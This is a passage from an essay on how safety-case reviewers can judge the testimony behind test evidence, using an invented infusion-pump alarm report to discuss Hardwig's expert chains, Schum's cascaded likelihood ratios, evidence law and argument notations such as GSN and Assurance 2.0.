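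A follower of Reid could accept all this and say that a commercial interest cancels default trust. Both sides would then ask the manufacturer to support its main claims. They would still disagree about small matters such as the date of a test, which Reid's follower would accept on the manufacturer's word and a strict follower of Hume would not. Reid's approach seems more sensible here, provided that nobody gains from a wrong date and the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

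Hume's approach suits the statements that approval depends on, but it is hard to follow. The laboratory may offer an accreditation certificate as a reason to trust its report, but the certificate is itself an assessor's word. The reviewer would have a better reason if someone independent had repeated a sample of the laboratory's earlier tests and got the same results. The reviewer would still be taking that person's word, but that person would have direct experience of how often the laboratory was right.

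### Results that nobody can vouch for alone

Hume and Reid mostly had in mind one person telling another something the speaker knows. Hardwig noticed that modern research often has no such speaker. His example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment, and that about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 collecting data. The team then split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 they were looking for.

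A few people drafted the paper and the others met to argue over it. Hardwig writes that many of the authors would still not know how the team had arrived at a given number. They were all experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

Hardwig describes how knowledge passes through such a team with five people, A to E. If a technician checks the cable for the analyst, the pump's people fit the pattern:

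- The technician knows that the cable was loose.
- The tester knows that the other 400 runs passed on build 3.2.
- The analyst relies on the technician, and adds that if the cable was loose, the 12 silent runs show nothing about the alarm.
- The report's author relies on the tester and the analyst, and adds that if both are right, the alarm passed every valid test.
- The safety-case author relies on the report's author.

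Hardwig asks whether anybody here knows that the alarm passed every valid test, and he leaves his readers to choose between two answers. One is that the last two people know it "vicariously", without having the evidence. The other is that only the group knows it, so its members should say "we know" and not "I know".

Either way, no one in the chain can vouch for the whole result from first-hand knowledge. If a reviewer asks the project leader to confirm that "the results are correct", the leader can do so only by repeating what others have said. It is more useful to ask each person about the part they did.

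Hardwig also insists that such a chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Learning that someone else has good evidence for a claim gives a person a reason to believe it but doesn't strengthen the case for it. So three managers who sign the pump report because they trust the analyst add nothing to the case that the alarm works. They may still have something useful to say about the analyst if they have seen how his earlier judgements turned out.

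Walton and Hardwig disagree about how far a reviewer should press an expert. Walton concludes that it is generally a mistake to trust experts and better to question them. Hardwig thinks a layperson may raise objections but has to let the experts judge them, because only the experts fully understand the methods. The reviewer could ask why a loose cable would silence 12 runs scattered over three days, but she might be unable to judge the answer. She can take it to another microphone engineer. Hardwig would say, correctly, that this only extends her dependence on experts, but the second engineer may have no stake in the pump.

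The premise of his pattern is that each person knows his or her part, and a reviewer can't assume that. She also has to check the "if" statements that the analyst and the report's author add, which are easy to overlook because they often have no record of their own. The technician's note about the cable and the tester's 400 results may both be on file and correct. But if the microphone has a second cable that was working all along, the 12 silent runs may have been real failures of the alarm.

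## How much does each link weaken the evidence, and where can the tracing stop?

Anyone in the pump chain could be wrong, so a report that the alarm passed is weaker evidence than the pass itself. Probability theory can show how much weaker. Schum's cascade also applies to test reports. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin reason from a witness's statement to an event, and then from the event to the question the court has to decide.

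The basic measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies her prior odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so her odds stay the same. If she began at even odds that a pump was safe, evidence with a ratio of 4 would bring her to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

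### From a result to a report of it

Suppose a safe pump truly passes all the alarm tests with probability p, and an unsafe pump does so with probability q. The likelihood ratio of a true pass is then p/q. With the invented values p = 0.99 and q = 0.05, it is 19.8.

The reader sees only somebody's statement that the pump passed. After a true pass, the reporter says "pass" with probability h, the hit rate. When there was no true pass, the reporter still says "pass" with probability f, the false-positive rate. So a reader can hear "pass" about a safe pump in two ways. Either the pump passed and the reporter said so, which has probability hp, or it didn't pass and the reporter said it did, which has probability f(1 − p). The same reasoning applies to an unsafe pump, with q in place of p. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore:

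[hp + f(1 − p)] / [hq + f(1 − q)]

If h = 0.99 and f = 0.10, the top line is 0.9811 and the bottom line is 0.1445, so the ratio is 6.8, about a third of the ratio for a true pass. The ratio falls mostly because the bottom line rises. An unsafe pump passes by luck and is correctly reported as passing with probability 0.0495, but it fails and is falsely reported as passing with probability 0.095, so a reported pass for an unsafe pump is about twice as likely to come from a bad report as from a lucky test.

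When a second person repeats the first person's report, the same formula applies, with 0.9811 in place of p and 0.1445 in place of q. The table uses the same two rates for every link unless otherwise noted.

| What the reader has | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the pump is safe, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The true result | 19.8 | 95% |
| A report through one link | 6.8 | 87% |
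| Two links | 4.3 | 81% |
| Three links | 3.2 | 76% |
| One link, with f cut to 0.01 | 16.6 | 94% |

After ten such links the ratio would be about 1.5, and the report would be nearly worthless.

In the last row, cutting the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.01 restores most of the lost value. The hit rate hardly matters in this example. If the reporter omitted one true pass in ten, so that h fell to 0.90, the ratio would drop only from 6.8 to 6.4. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking how a failed campaign could have been recorded as a pass than by asking whether the laboratory lost some good results.

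A better test can't make up for a poor reporter. A perfect test has p = 1 and q = 0, which reduces the formula to h/f. With the original rates, one report through this link can therefore be worth at most 9.9. Even if the laboratory ran 4,000 tests instead of 400, a report from the same reporter would still be worth less than 9.9.

Schum and Martin also found that a reader needs a more reliable reporter when the reported event is rare. For example, a test might be so strict that a safe pump passes only 9.9% of the time and an unsafe one 0.5%. A true pass would still have a ratio of 19.8. A report of a pass through the original link would have a ratio of only 1.8, because false reports would make up nearly half of the reported passes for safe pumps and about 95% of those for unsafe ones.

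The order of the links matters much less. Schum and Martin find that if each report depends only on the one before, a weak link does the same harm wherever it is. They also find that the chain can't be stronger than its weakest link, so a careful author at the end can't make up for a careless analyst near the start. The pump figures roughly agree, since a chain with one careless link (f = 0.10) and one careful link (f = 0.01) has a ratio of about 6.4 in either order.

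These calculations assume that the reporter's error rates are the same whether or not the pump is safe. Schum and Martin's full formula drops that assumption, with good reason in safety work. An unsafe pump causes awkward results close to a deadline, when people under pressure may be readier to blame the rig. If the false-positive rate rose to 0.30 for unsafe pumps and stayed at 0.10 for safe ones, a single link would cut the ratio to 2.9. A report can also be worth more than the result alone, because a tester who noticed something the test didn't measure may refuse to write "pass".

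A witness's behaviour can also be evidence. Schum and Martin show that testimony against the speaker's own preference deserves extra weight, so a laboratory that reports a failure to a paying customer deserves more belief than one that reports a success. They also show that refusing to answer or failing to produce evidence can count for as much as specific testimony, depending on what else is known. For example, if a reviewer asks for the rig's full log and never gets it, its absence is evidence.

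### Two campaigns, or one campaign in two documents

If a second laboratory tests the pump and sends its own report, and the two reports are independent, a reader can multiply their ratios to get about 46 (6.8 × 6.8). The reports are independent if, once the reader knows whether the pump is safe, reading one doesn't help predict the other.

If the manufacturer instead describes the first campaign in both a test report and a summary for the regulator, and the summary was copied from the report, the summary adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 6.8. A reader could easily miss this in a safety case where two circles with different document numbers support the same claim.

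Someone else may have watched the first campaign and written a separate account. If the two accounts have the same error rates and their errors are independent, the ratio for both together is 16.6. That is a useful gain, but no number of witnesses to one campaign can raise the ratio above 19.8, which is the ratio for the campaign itself. Schum and Martin say the second witness contributes whatever the first left undecided, so if the reader already trusted the first account completely, the second would add nothing.

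Without help, people are bad at noticing that a second report of the same fact adds less than the first. In an experiment that Schum and Martin report, 20 subjects judged evidence from a criminal case that included four instances in which two witnesses said the same thing. When the subjects judged the weight of each witness's testimony directly, they gave the second witness roughly 0.8 to 1.2 times the weight of the first. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities behind the testimony and the researchers combined them, the second witness's testimony had about 0.2 to 0.7 times the weight of the first's. The subjects knew enough to discount the repeated testimony, but their answers reflected this only when they were asked about the details.

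Two campaigns can also share a fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both laboratories used test software that counts any beep as an overdose alarm, so that every pump passes. The ratio for the two reports falls from 46 to about 14. Further campaigns with that software could not raise the ratio above 20, since an unsafe pump would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. A reviewer who is told that two results are independent should ask what the laboratories had in common, including software, staff and the version of the pump they received.

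### Can anyone supply the real rates?

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed putting estimates into formulas like this one to calculate how far to trust a whole safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements by conditional probabilities. Six scored belief separately from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages. Where they could reproduce a published example, they looked for a small change to it that would give an absurd answer, and they found one for nine of the twelve techniques.

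One technique gave an overall score of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the support for safety in an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Replacing the good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence lowered the score only to 0.77. Then relabelling 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence, lowered it to 0.08. Under a second technique, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the analysts had found every hazard fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

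Graydon and Holloway's most pointed example concerns the method of Nair and colleagues, which scores a hazard log partly by asking about the people who produced it. The questions include whether a different person checked the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. In the hypothetical case, one engineer writes the log and another checks it, and both have a long record of very poor work. Every question gets a "yes", because a record of incompetence is also information on competence, and the log gets a very high score for trustworthiness.

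Graydon and Holloway accepted that a method could fail on a few contrived arguments and still do well on most others, but said that only experiments or historical studies could establish this. They found one experiment, in which 31 master's students judged sample arguments. The method's predictions differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements changed when they judged the same argument again. That was encouraging, but the researchers had used the students' answers both to set up the method and to assess it. Graydon and Holloway also knew of no trustworthy source for the numbers that the methods need. They concluded that nobody could plausibly justify using such scores to decide which critical systems to put into service.

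The figures for the pump have the same problem. Nobody has measured how often an infusion-pump laboratory reports a pass after a failure, and the 0.10 is invented, so writing "likelihood ratio 6.8" in a safety case would be a mistake. Multiplying ratios from many good reports until they outweighed a bad one would be worse, because a failed test should lead somebody to find out why it failed.

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the invented rates, though. Whenever a reporter can say "pass" when there wasn't one and knows nothing else about the pump's safety, the report is weaker evidence than the result itself. A copy adds nothing to its original, whatever the rates are, and the limit of h/f applies to any test. Graydon and Holloway don't claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong.

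Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, uses probability models in roughly this way. He thinks engineers can use "what if" trials to learn which kinds of evidence are worth asking for, though he doesn't want numerical scores in most safety cases. In his example, a program has passed its tests and a formal mathematical check. He then adds a review of whether the specification was clear enough to test against. The review "vouches for" the test results but isn't direct evidence about the program. Adding it raises the score in his model from 0.49 to 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the evidence separates a correct program from an incorrect one. This is equivalent to more than doubling the likelihood ratio for the evidence as a whole, from about 2.9 to about 7.3.

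### Who vouches for the voucher?

The review in Rushby's example also relies on somebody's word. A reader could ask who did the review, then who checked that person's qualifications, and so on without end.

The consultancy Adelard encountered this problem when it wrote model safety arguments for autonomous vehicles that use machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) split the claim that some evidence demonstrates X into two claims, that the evidence purports to demonstrate X and that the evidence is trustworthy. In a note on their diagram, they warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". Graydon and Holloway had noticed a related problem, which is that an author can always replace evidence with more argument.

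The regress is less alarming in practice than in principle, because questions further back often have less to add. Suppose an auditor studies the pump laboratory and reports that its false-positive rate is 0.01, not 0.10. A reader who is 90% sure that the auditor is right, and would otherwise go back to 0.10, should use an average of 0.019. That raises the ratio for the report from 6.8 to 14.5. If the reader then checked the auditor so thoroughly that no doubt remained, the ratio would rise only to 16.6. (The rates are still invented, but no amount of checking on the laboratory can make its report worth more than the test result.)

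There are several rules for deciding when a reviewer can stop tracing. Adelard's is to deal with the questions about trust in one place. If the same reasons for trust apply throughout a safety case, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest making one separate top-level claim that the evidence is trustworthy. That claim could rest on good processes, competent people, version control and adequate security. The manufacturer then has to establish the laboratory's competence only once, instead of under each of 50 test reports.

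The reviewer still has to decide how far to pursue a shared claim, and Adelard says that evidence about evidence needs trust too. If the claim is false, all 50 reports weaken at once, just as the same faulty software weakened both campaigns. The claim may also be too general to reveal a particular mistake. A laboratory with excellent procedures could still have let an analyst set aside 12 runs on a guess, so the reviewer also needs to ask about any unusual steps in the chain.

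Another rule is to stop tracing at a person who is accountable for the statement. Adelard's top claim does this by counting a system as acceptably safe when its safety requirements are met well enough for the responsible duty holders to sign them off. A signature can improve the evidence if it makes the signatory check more carefully. An engineer who could lose her licence over a false report may insist on seeing the full log, which would lower the false-positive rate. But a director who signs 200 reports a year has probably looked at few of the logs, so the reader can hold him liable but has little more reason to believe the result. A signature also doesn't prevent honest mistakes that the signatory couldn't have noticed.

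A better place to stop is where a second, independent source supports the same fact. If the pump stores its own record of every alarm, a reviewer can compare that record with the rig's log. When both show 400 alarms at matching times, she no longer needs to settle every doubt about the microphone, because the two records would have to be wrong in the same way. She still has to check that the sources are independent, which also depends on testimony, but that is a fairly narrow question. The main drawback is cost, and for an event that left only one record, there may be no second source.

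A reviewer can sometimes stop tracing because further answers wouldn't change the decision. In the train-door example, the calculated rate of openings was a tenth of what the safety case allowed, but it depended on the fitters recording broken locks. If they missed half of them, the true rate would be twice as high and still well within the limit. The conclusion would fail only if they recorded one in ten or fewer. If the reviewer has good reason to think the fitters recorded most broken locks, she can stop asking about their notebooks.

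This rule directs effort to the links that matter, but reviewers can easily misuse it by testing each link alone. The door rate would stay within the limit if only the lock figure were four times too low, or if only the false-command rate were three times too low. If both were wrong by those amounts, the true rate would be twelve times the calculated one and above the limit. The reviewer therefore has to vary several links at once when they could plausibly all be wrong.

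Rushby uses a stricter standard from philosophy called indefeasibility. A belief meets it when people have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information they can imagine would change their minds. He explains it with Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who looks at a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so her belief is justified only by luck. If this were a safety case, Rushby would fault her for not considering that the clock might have stopped.

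In Rushby's scheme, an author gathers evidence for a claim until its combined weight crosses some threshold, and also answers every defeater, or reason to doubt the claim or its support. For example, a defeater for test results is that the software tested is not the software in use. The claim then counts as a settled fact, and the rest of the argument is ordinary logic. In theory, this gives the tracing a definite end. Rushby objects to adding further claims about confidence after that, and he cites a complaint by Hawkins and colleagues about arguments that go on "ad infinitum" because authors add such claims just in case.

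The weakness is the phrase "none that they can imagine", because a reader of the pump report who had never thought that runs might have been set aside would have felt entitled to stop tracing. Because people tend to look for support for what they already believe, Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view to search for defeaters, and he wants the author to record their challenges and the replies. This makes an oversight less likely but can't rule it out.

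The threshold causes another problem when a case has many branches. If an argument needs 100 independent sub-claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. Rushby mentions multiplying the probabilities as a conservative option, but he prefers to accept the top claim when every part crosses its threshold. This works only if the threshold is much higher than a single item would need.

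It seems sensible to start from the decision and skip any link that couldn't affect it, either alone or in combination with others. For the remaining links, a second way of establishing the fact is worth seeking where false reports are likely or the reporter has a strong interest. A shared claim and a responsible signatory are enough for routine matters such as calibration dates. Rushby's search for defeaters works best as a check on the decision to stop tracing. The reviewer asks a colleague what could still make the evidence worthless, and resumes tracing if the colleague thinks of something.

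### How courts decide where to stop

A trial has to end, so a court can't wait for a complete answer to the regress. The US Federal Rules of Evidence set out what a party must show before a court will consider an item, and when the burden shifts to the other side.

The hearsay rule excludes second-hand statements unless an exception applies. If one such statement contains another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each. For example, a manager's memo that repeats what a technician said needs one exception for the memo and another for the technician's account. Many everyday documents would fail this test without the exception for business records.

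Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence contains the hearsay exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. A business or other organisation must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The records keeper or another qualified person can establish all this in court or in a written certificate, so no one has to find the person who made the entry. The court then admits the record unless the other side shows that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

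Safety reviewers can use the reasoning behind the exception. People tend to keep accurate records when they rely on them for their own work, and courts are warier of records prepared with a lawsuit in mind. The fitters' list of broken locks looks good by this standard if they used it to order spare parts, since a missing entry would have left them without a lock. The pump report looks worse, because the laboratory wrote it to help the manufacturer get approval. The rig's automatic log falls between the two, which is a reason to ask for it as well as the report.

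Authentication concerns the narrower question of whether an item is what the party offering it claims. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support a finding that it is. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* notes that this is a lower standard than proving the item genuine on the balance of probabilities. For electronic material, a certificate can often replace a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certificate for data copied from a device or file, with the qualified person certifying that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing their digital fingerprints.

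Either certificate lets the court stop asking whether the record is authentic, provided that the other side has had notice and a fair chance to challenge it. The contents could still be wrong, for example if the tester typed in the wrong build number, and the other side can still raise other objections, including hearsay. In a criminal trial, the defendant may also have a right to question the person behind a certificate, which is why the analyst had to testify about the New Mexico blood report.

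Machine-generated conclusions fit these rules badly. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party can currently offer evidence such as an AI-generated estimate of damages, usually by showing only that it is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on whether it is reliable. The proposed Rule 707 would close that gap, but convention would still set a stopping point, because the rule would exempt simple instruments such as thermometers and scales, as Proskauer explains.

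Rule 707 is still not in force. The drafting committee heard expert panels on it on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. That difficulty would make it hard to know when the rule applied. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

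The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a narrower gap. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that existing rules work when an expert relies on an AI tool, because the expert has to show that the tool is reliable, but that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His title refers to a "hearsay solution", which would be a change from the view in the Google Earth case that a machine's output isn't hearsay.

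A second proposal, Rule 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. The side objecting to an item would first have to give some evidence that AI had fabricated it. The side offering the item would then have to prove it more likely than not to be genuine. In May the drafting committee declined to publish for comment this proposal, which was also on the October agenda. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge, which Baker Botts suggests may be one reason the committee seems divided.

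Courts can set low thresholds for admitting evidence partly because admitting an item doesn't mean believing it. An opposing lawyer can demand documents, question witnesses and call a rival expert, and the judge or jury can still give the item no weight. A safety case often has no opponent except the reviewer. If she admits a calibration certificate as readily as a court would, she also has to challenge it as an opposing lawyer would. She can do that only if the manufacturer has kept the log, the names of those involved and the 12 discarded runs where she can get them.

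## How can an argument diagram show who vouches for the evidence?

A reviewer of the pump's safety case will probably begin with the diagram. In plain GSN, the part about the alarm is a rectangle containing the goal "the overdose alarm sounds in time when the drug flows too fast", with an arrow down to a circle containing "Overdose-alarm test report, TR-017". (The report number is as invented as the pump.)

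The circle shows her only which document to fetch. The report gives the number of tests and the software build, but not the 12 discarded runs or the analyst who discarded them. The diagram doesn't show any of the five people in the chain or the rig's log.

Designers of argument notations have devised several ways to add information around the circle that represents an item of evidence. Most of these deal with the quality of evidence in general, so an author has to adapt them to show who vouches for the item.

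### Notes and a reworded goal

The simplest addition is a note. In GSN, a context note gives information that readers need in order to interpret an element, and a justification note gives the author's reason for thinking it adequate. Graydon quotes guidance in which a context note beside a fault tree solution states the basis on which the author puts that evidence forward. With both notes, the pump fragment might read:

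- Goal: the overdose alarm sounds in time when the drug flows too fast.
  - Solution: test report TR-017.
    - Context: the laboratory ran the tests on build 3.2, under procedure AP-4.
    - Justification: the laboratory is accredited for alarm testing.

An author could name the tester in the context note, but GSN doesn't require it, and there is little room, since SCSC lists the "essay in the box" as a common error. The justification note is a bigger problem because GSN lets an author state a justification without supporting it. An author can write "the laboratory is accredited" and leave it there, even though a reviewer would want to ask questions about that claim.

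SCSC's evidence-assertion goal helps more. It goes between the goal and the circle and contains the claim "all 400 overdose-alarm tests passed on build 3.2", which the reviewer can at least try to disprove. But that wording leaves out who judged that the tests passed.

The diagram would name the speaker again if the item read "the report's author states that all 400 overdose-alarm tests passed on build 3.2". This wording separates her statement from the fact she reports, so whoever writes the safety case has to argue from one to the other. The method of McCardel and colleagues also works better with this wording, because an imagined opponent who has to accept only that she reported 400 passes can still doubt that the tests passed.

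### Claim points and a second argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, lists ways software tests can fail to support a claim. Several involve people or the handling of results, which may, for instance, be corrupted between collection and analysis. If the pump's safety case addressed every such doubt directly under the alarm goal, readers would have trouble finding the argument about the alarm.

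Hawkins and colleagues therefore divide the case in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument and deals with its assurance deficits, the gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence.

An assurance claim point connects the two arguments. It is a small, named black rectangle that the author draws on a line of the safety argument to mark the assertion behind that line. On a line between a goal and its sub-goals, the assertion is that the sub-goals are enough to support the goal. On a line to a context note, it is that the context is the right one. On a line to a solution, it is that the evidence is good enough for the claim above it. SCSC added claim points to GSN in the 2021 version of its standard.

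The pump fragment keeps its goal and circle, and the line between them now has a black rectangle labelled ACP1. The argument for ACP1 is on another page, and its top claim is that there is sufficient confidence in TR-017 as support for the alarm goal. This divides into two claims, that the report is trustworthy and that it is appropriate for this use. For each of these, the author has to show that it has credible support, that someone has identified the assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

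A deficit can be acceptable if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if the safety argument doesn't depend much on the point. Suppose the author lists the deficit "the analyst may have blamed the rig for real alarm failures". The safety argument does depend on this, so the author has to support the analyst's guess by showing that real failures are unlikely, perhaps from the pump's own alarm records.

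This works only if the author knows about the 12 runs and thinks to list them. The claim that someone has identified the deficits also rests on someone's word, and the pattern doesn't require the author to name that person.

The paper's worked example has the same gap. Hawkins and colleagues build part of a confidence argument for the design document of an imaginary insulin pump. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. They answer that there are no field reports of faults in the word processor, and that testing the pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. Another deficit is that patients might have altered their pumps, to which they answer that patients are generally considered responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that checks inside the pump would probably detect it. In this fragment, they name nobody who looked for these reports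 and don't mention the designer who wrote the document. The strength of "there are no reports" depends on how well someone looked, as it did with "no incidents were found" for the hospital log.

The rule that the safety argument may contain only claims about the system also makes it hard to place the evidence assertion. "All 400 tests passed" is a claim about tests, so a strict reader would move it to the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues break this rule themselves, since one of their goals is that stress testing demonstrates that a component can tolerate certain forces. It seems better to bend the rule, because without the evidence assertion a reader of the main diagram sees only a title and a reference number for the evidence.

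In the paper that separates three meanings of "evidence", Graydon and Holloway also propose a model for citing evidence in a safety argument, with a related extension to GSN. Keeping the three meanings apart would help with the pump, where the process was 412 runs, the information is 400 passes and the document is TR-017. Anyone who saw both numbers together would ask about the other 12 runs. SCSC's 2021 standard has extensions for argument patterns, modules, confidence arguments and challenges, but none specifically for citing evidence.

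### The step from evidence to claim in CAE

In CAE, the author uses a box between the evidence and the claim to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Adelard studied real safety cases and reduced the steps it found to five standard kinds, called blocks. The block for the bottom row is evidence incorporation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write in *Assurance 2.0* that its box "documents a human assessment" that the evidence establishes the claim. So the box is testimony too, but it has no standard place for the assessor's name.

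One of their examples resembles the pump case. To argue that a test process is sound, they use three sub-claims: the oracle is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software tested is the actual software. They also add a side-claim, which is an extra claim needed to make the step logically complete. In this example, the side-claim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process. In the pump laboratory, the three sub-claims could all be true and the side-claim false, because an analyst can discard real failures after a sound test.

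An author who tried to support the side-claim would therefore have a good chance of finding the 12 runs. But side-claims are easy to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side-claims for brevity when outlining a case, though a real application would need them in full.

The expanded version of the block uses Adelard's split between what an item purports to demonstrate and whether it can be trusted. The pump fragment becomes:

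- Claim: the evidence demonstrates that all 400 alarm tests passed on build 3.2.
  - Sub-claim: the evidence purports to demonstrate this. Evidence: test report TR-017.
  - Sub-claim: the evidence is trustworthy. Evidence: accreditation certificate, staff training records, version-control records.

Anyone who can read TR-017 can check what it purports to show. Any doubt about the people who produced it applies only to the claim that it is trustworthy. This is an improvement on a plain circle, where an author can overlook that doubt.

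However, the claim treats trustworthiness as a property of the document, so one claim has to cover the tester, the analyst, the report's author and the approver. The certificate and the training records would look the same whether the analyst had proved the cable was loose or only guessed. If the manufacturer uses Adelard's single shared trust claim for the whole safety case, that claim has to cover the people behind every item of evidence.

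### From what someone measured to what it means

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) divides the use of evidence into two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which stays close to what the testers did. That claim then supports another about "something useful", normally through an established theory. In one example, the measured claim is "no failures in *n* tests", the useful claim is that the system has achieved a reliability of 0.99, and a statistical theory of testing connects them.

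An example from the Second World War shows how an error can slip in between the steps of an argument. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count left out every plane that had been shot down. The measured claim should therefore be that the fuselage can survive the heaviest damage, which changes the useful claim. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes.

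The 400 passes in the pump report are also a selection from a larger set of runs. If the author has to state what the laboratory measured, the accurate version is "in 412 runs on build 3.2, the rig recorded the alarm in 400 and no alarm in 12". To conclude from this that "the alarm is reliable", the author needs a reason for ignoring the 12, and that reason is the analyst's judgement. The judgement is now a step in the argument, where a reviewer can see it and object to it.

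Bloomfield and Rushby also attach a side-claim about provenance to the measured claim. The author has to show that the testers tested the real product, that the oracle and measuring equipment were trustworthy, and that someone performed a sound procedure correctly. An assessor may judge the evidence and its provenance together or separately. If she judges them separately, she might be 95% sure of the measured claim if the provenance is good, and 90% sure that it is. Multiplying the two gives about 86%, and adding up the two doubts gives a slightly more cautious 85%. Any such figures would be guesses for the pump, but the two judgements are worth keeping separate even without numbers, because nobody could later tell from a single overall judgement how much of her doubt was about the laboratory.

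Much of the detail about provenance stays outside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby use the name "evidence assembly" for collecting observations, combining them and packaging them with information about the oracle, the test suite and the versions used. When a laboratory reruns some of its tests, evidence assembly updates the combined result and makes it available to the argument. This could do harm in the case of the pump, where the laboratory reran 12 tests. The update would replace 12 silent runs with 12 passes, raising the count from 388 passes to 400, and nothing on the diagram would show the earlier count. The old results have to stay in the package, and the measured claim has to refer to them.

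### What a reader still can't find

Here is how the devices compare for a reader who wants to know whose word she is taking:

| Device | Does it name a speaker? | Does it state the speaker's basis? | Does it show that two items rest on the same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GSN solution | No | No | No |
| Context or justification note | If the author chooses | If the author chooses | No |
| Evidence-assertion goal | Not in its usual wording | No | No |
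| Claim point with confidence argument | If the author chooses | In part, as reasons for trusting the item | Only if the author looks for shared doubts |
| Adelard's separate trust claim | No | In part, as good process and competent people | No |
| Assurance 2.0's measured claim and provenance side-claim | No | In part, as equipment, version and procedure | No |

None of these devices requires a person's name. Several call for reasons to trust the item, but these are usually facts about the organisation or the equipment rather than what a particular person saw. A reader told that "the procedure was sound" still doesn't know whether the person making the claim watched the tests or read about them afterwards.

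The last column matters because two circles can look independent when they aren't. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to check whether separate lines of argument share the same assurance deficits. A careful author who does so might discover that one analyst vouches for two reports, but no symbol on the diagram would show this to a reader.

The names missing from a diagram are often already in the documents it cites. Adelard's report on safety arguments for autonomous vehicles has a document-control page that names the person who verified it and the person who approved it, and gives a review number for each version. Engineers routinely record these details but leave them out when they draw the document as a circle in the diagram. Even with the control page, readers can't tell from the word "verified" beside a name what that person checked.

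### Four entries for each statement

A note with four entries would fill most of these gaps: who the speaker is, what exactly the speaker asserts, on what basis, and what relevant things the speaker did not see. For the pump report, with invented names, two such notes might read:

| Entry | Note on the test report | Note on the discarded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A. Moss, report's author | P. Hale, analyst |
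| Assertion | All 400 overdose-alarm tests passed on build 3.2 | The rig was at fault in 12 further runs, and the alarm was not |
| Basis | The tester's run sheets and Hale's summary | The rig's log, and a loose cable he found the next morning |
| Not seen | The runs, the rig's log and the pump's screen | The runs, and the cable while the tests were under way |

Moss's basis includes Hale's summary, so Hale also needs a note, and that note reveals the 12 runs. The author keeps adding notes until one of the usual reasons for stopping applies, such as an independent record of the same fact.

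Stating the basis for an assertion can expose a weakness that readers of the assertion alone would have no reason to suspect. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine developers who claim that a test oracle is sound and offer as evidence that it was extensively validated. A critic then learns that the validation used the previous version of the system and that the requirements have changed a little since. Without more information, nobody can tell from this evidence whether the oracle is sound for the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value.

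The "not seen" entry is the least common of the four and probably the most useful, because people seldom volunteer what they didn't look at. Each item in it also gives a reviewer a possible defeater. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses the term "undermining defeater" for a reason why an evidence assertion would be wrong. In its example, tests are supposed to be a random sample of normal use, and someone who isn't satisfied with how the testers chose them should be less confident that the sample is random. Similarly, "Moss did not see the rig's log" suggests the defeater "the log contains runs that the report leaves out".

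Clarissa, a prototype software tool for Assurance 2.0, could track such challenges. By default, readers count as agreeing with a step unless they attach a defeater to it. Each defeater can have its own argument for or against it, which stays in the case for later reviewers. However, this default makes an unexamined step look the same as one that everybody has examined and accepted. The "not seen" entries would at least give the reviewer somewhere to start.

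The names also help a reviewer find other evidence that the same person vouched for. Suppose that, under another goal, the pump's safety case cites a maintenance record stating that the rig was in working order on all three days of testing. The record has its own circle and document number. If it also has a note, a reviewer can search the notes for "P. Hale" and find that he signed it. He has vouched both that the rig worked on all three days and that it failed 12 times. There may be a good explanation, perhaps that his maintenance check didn't cover the microphone cable, but the reviewer now knows to ask for it.

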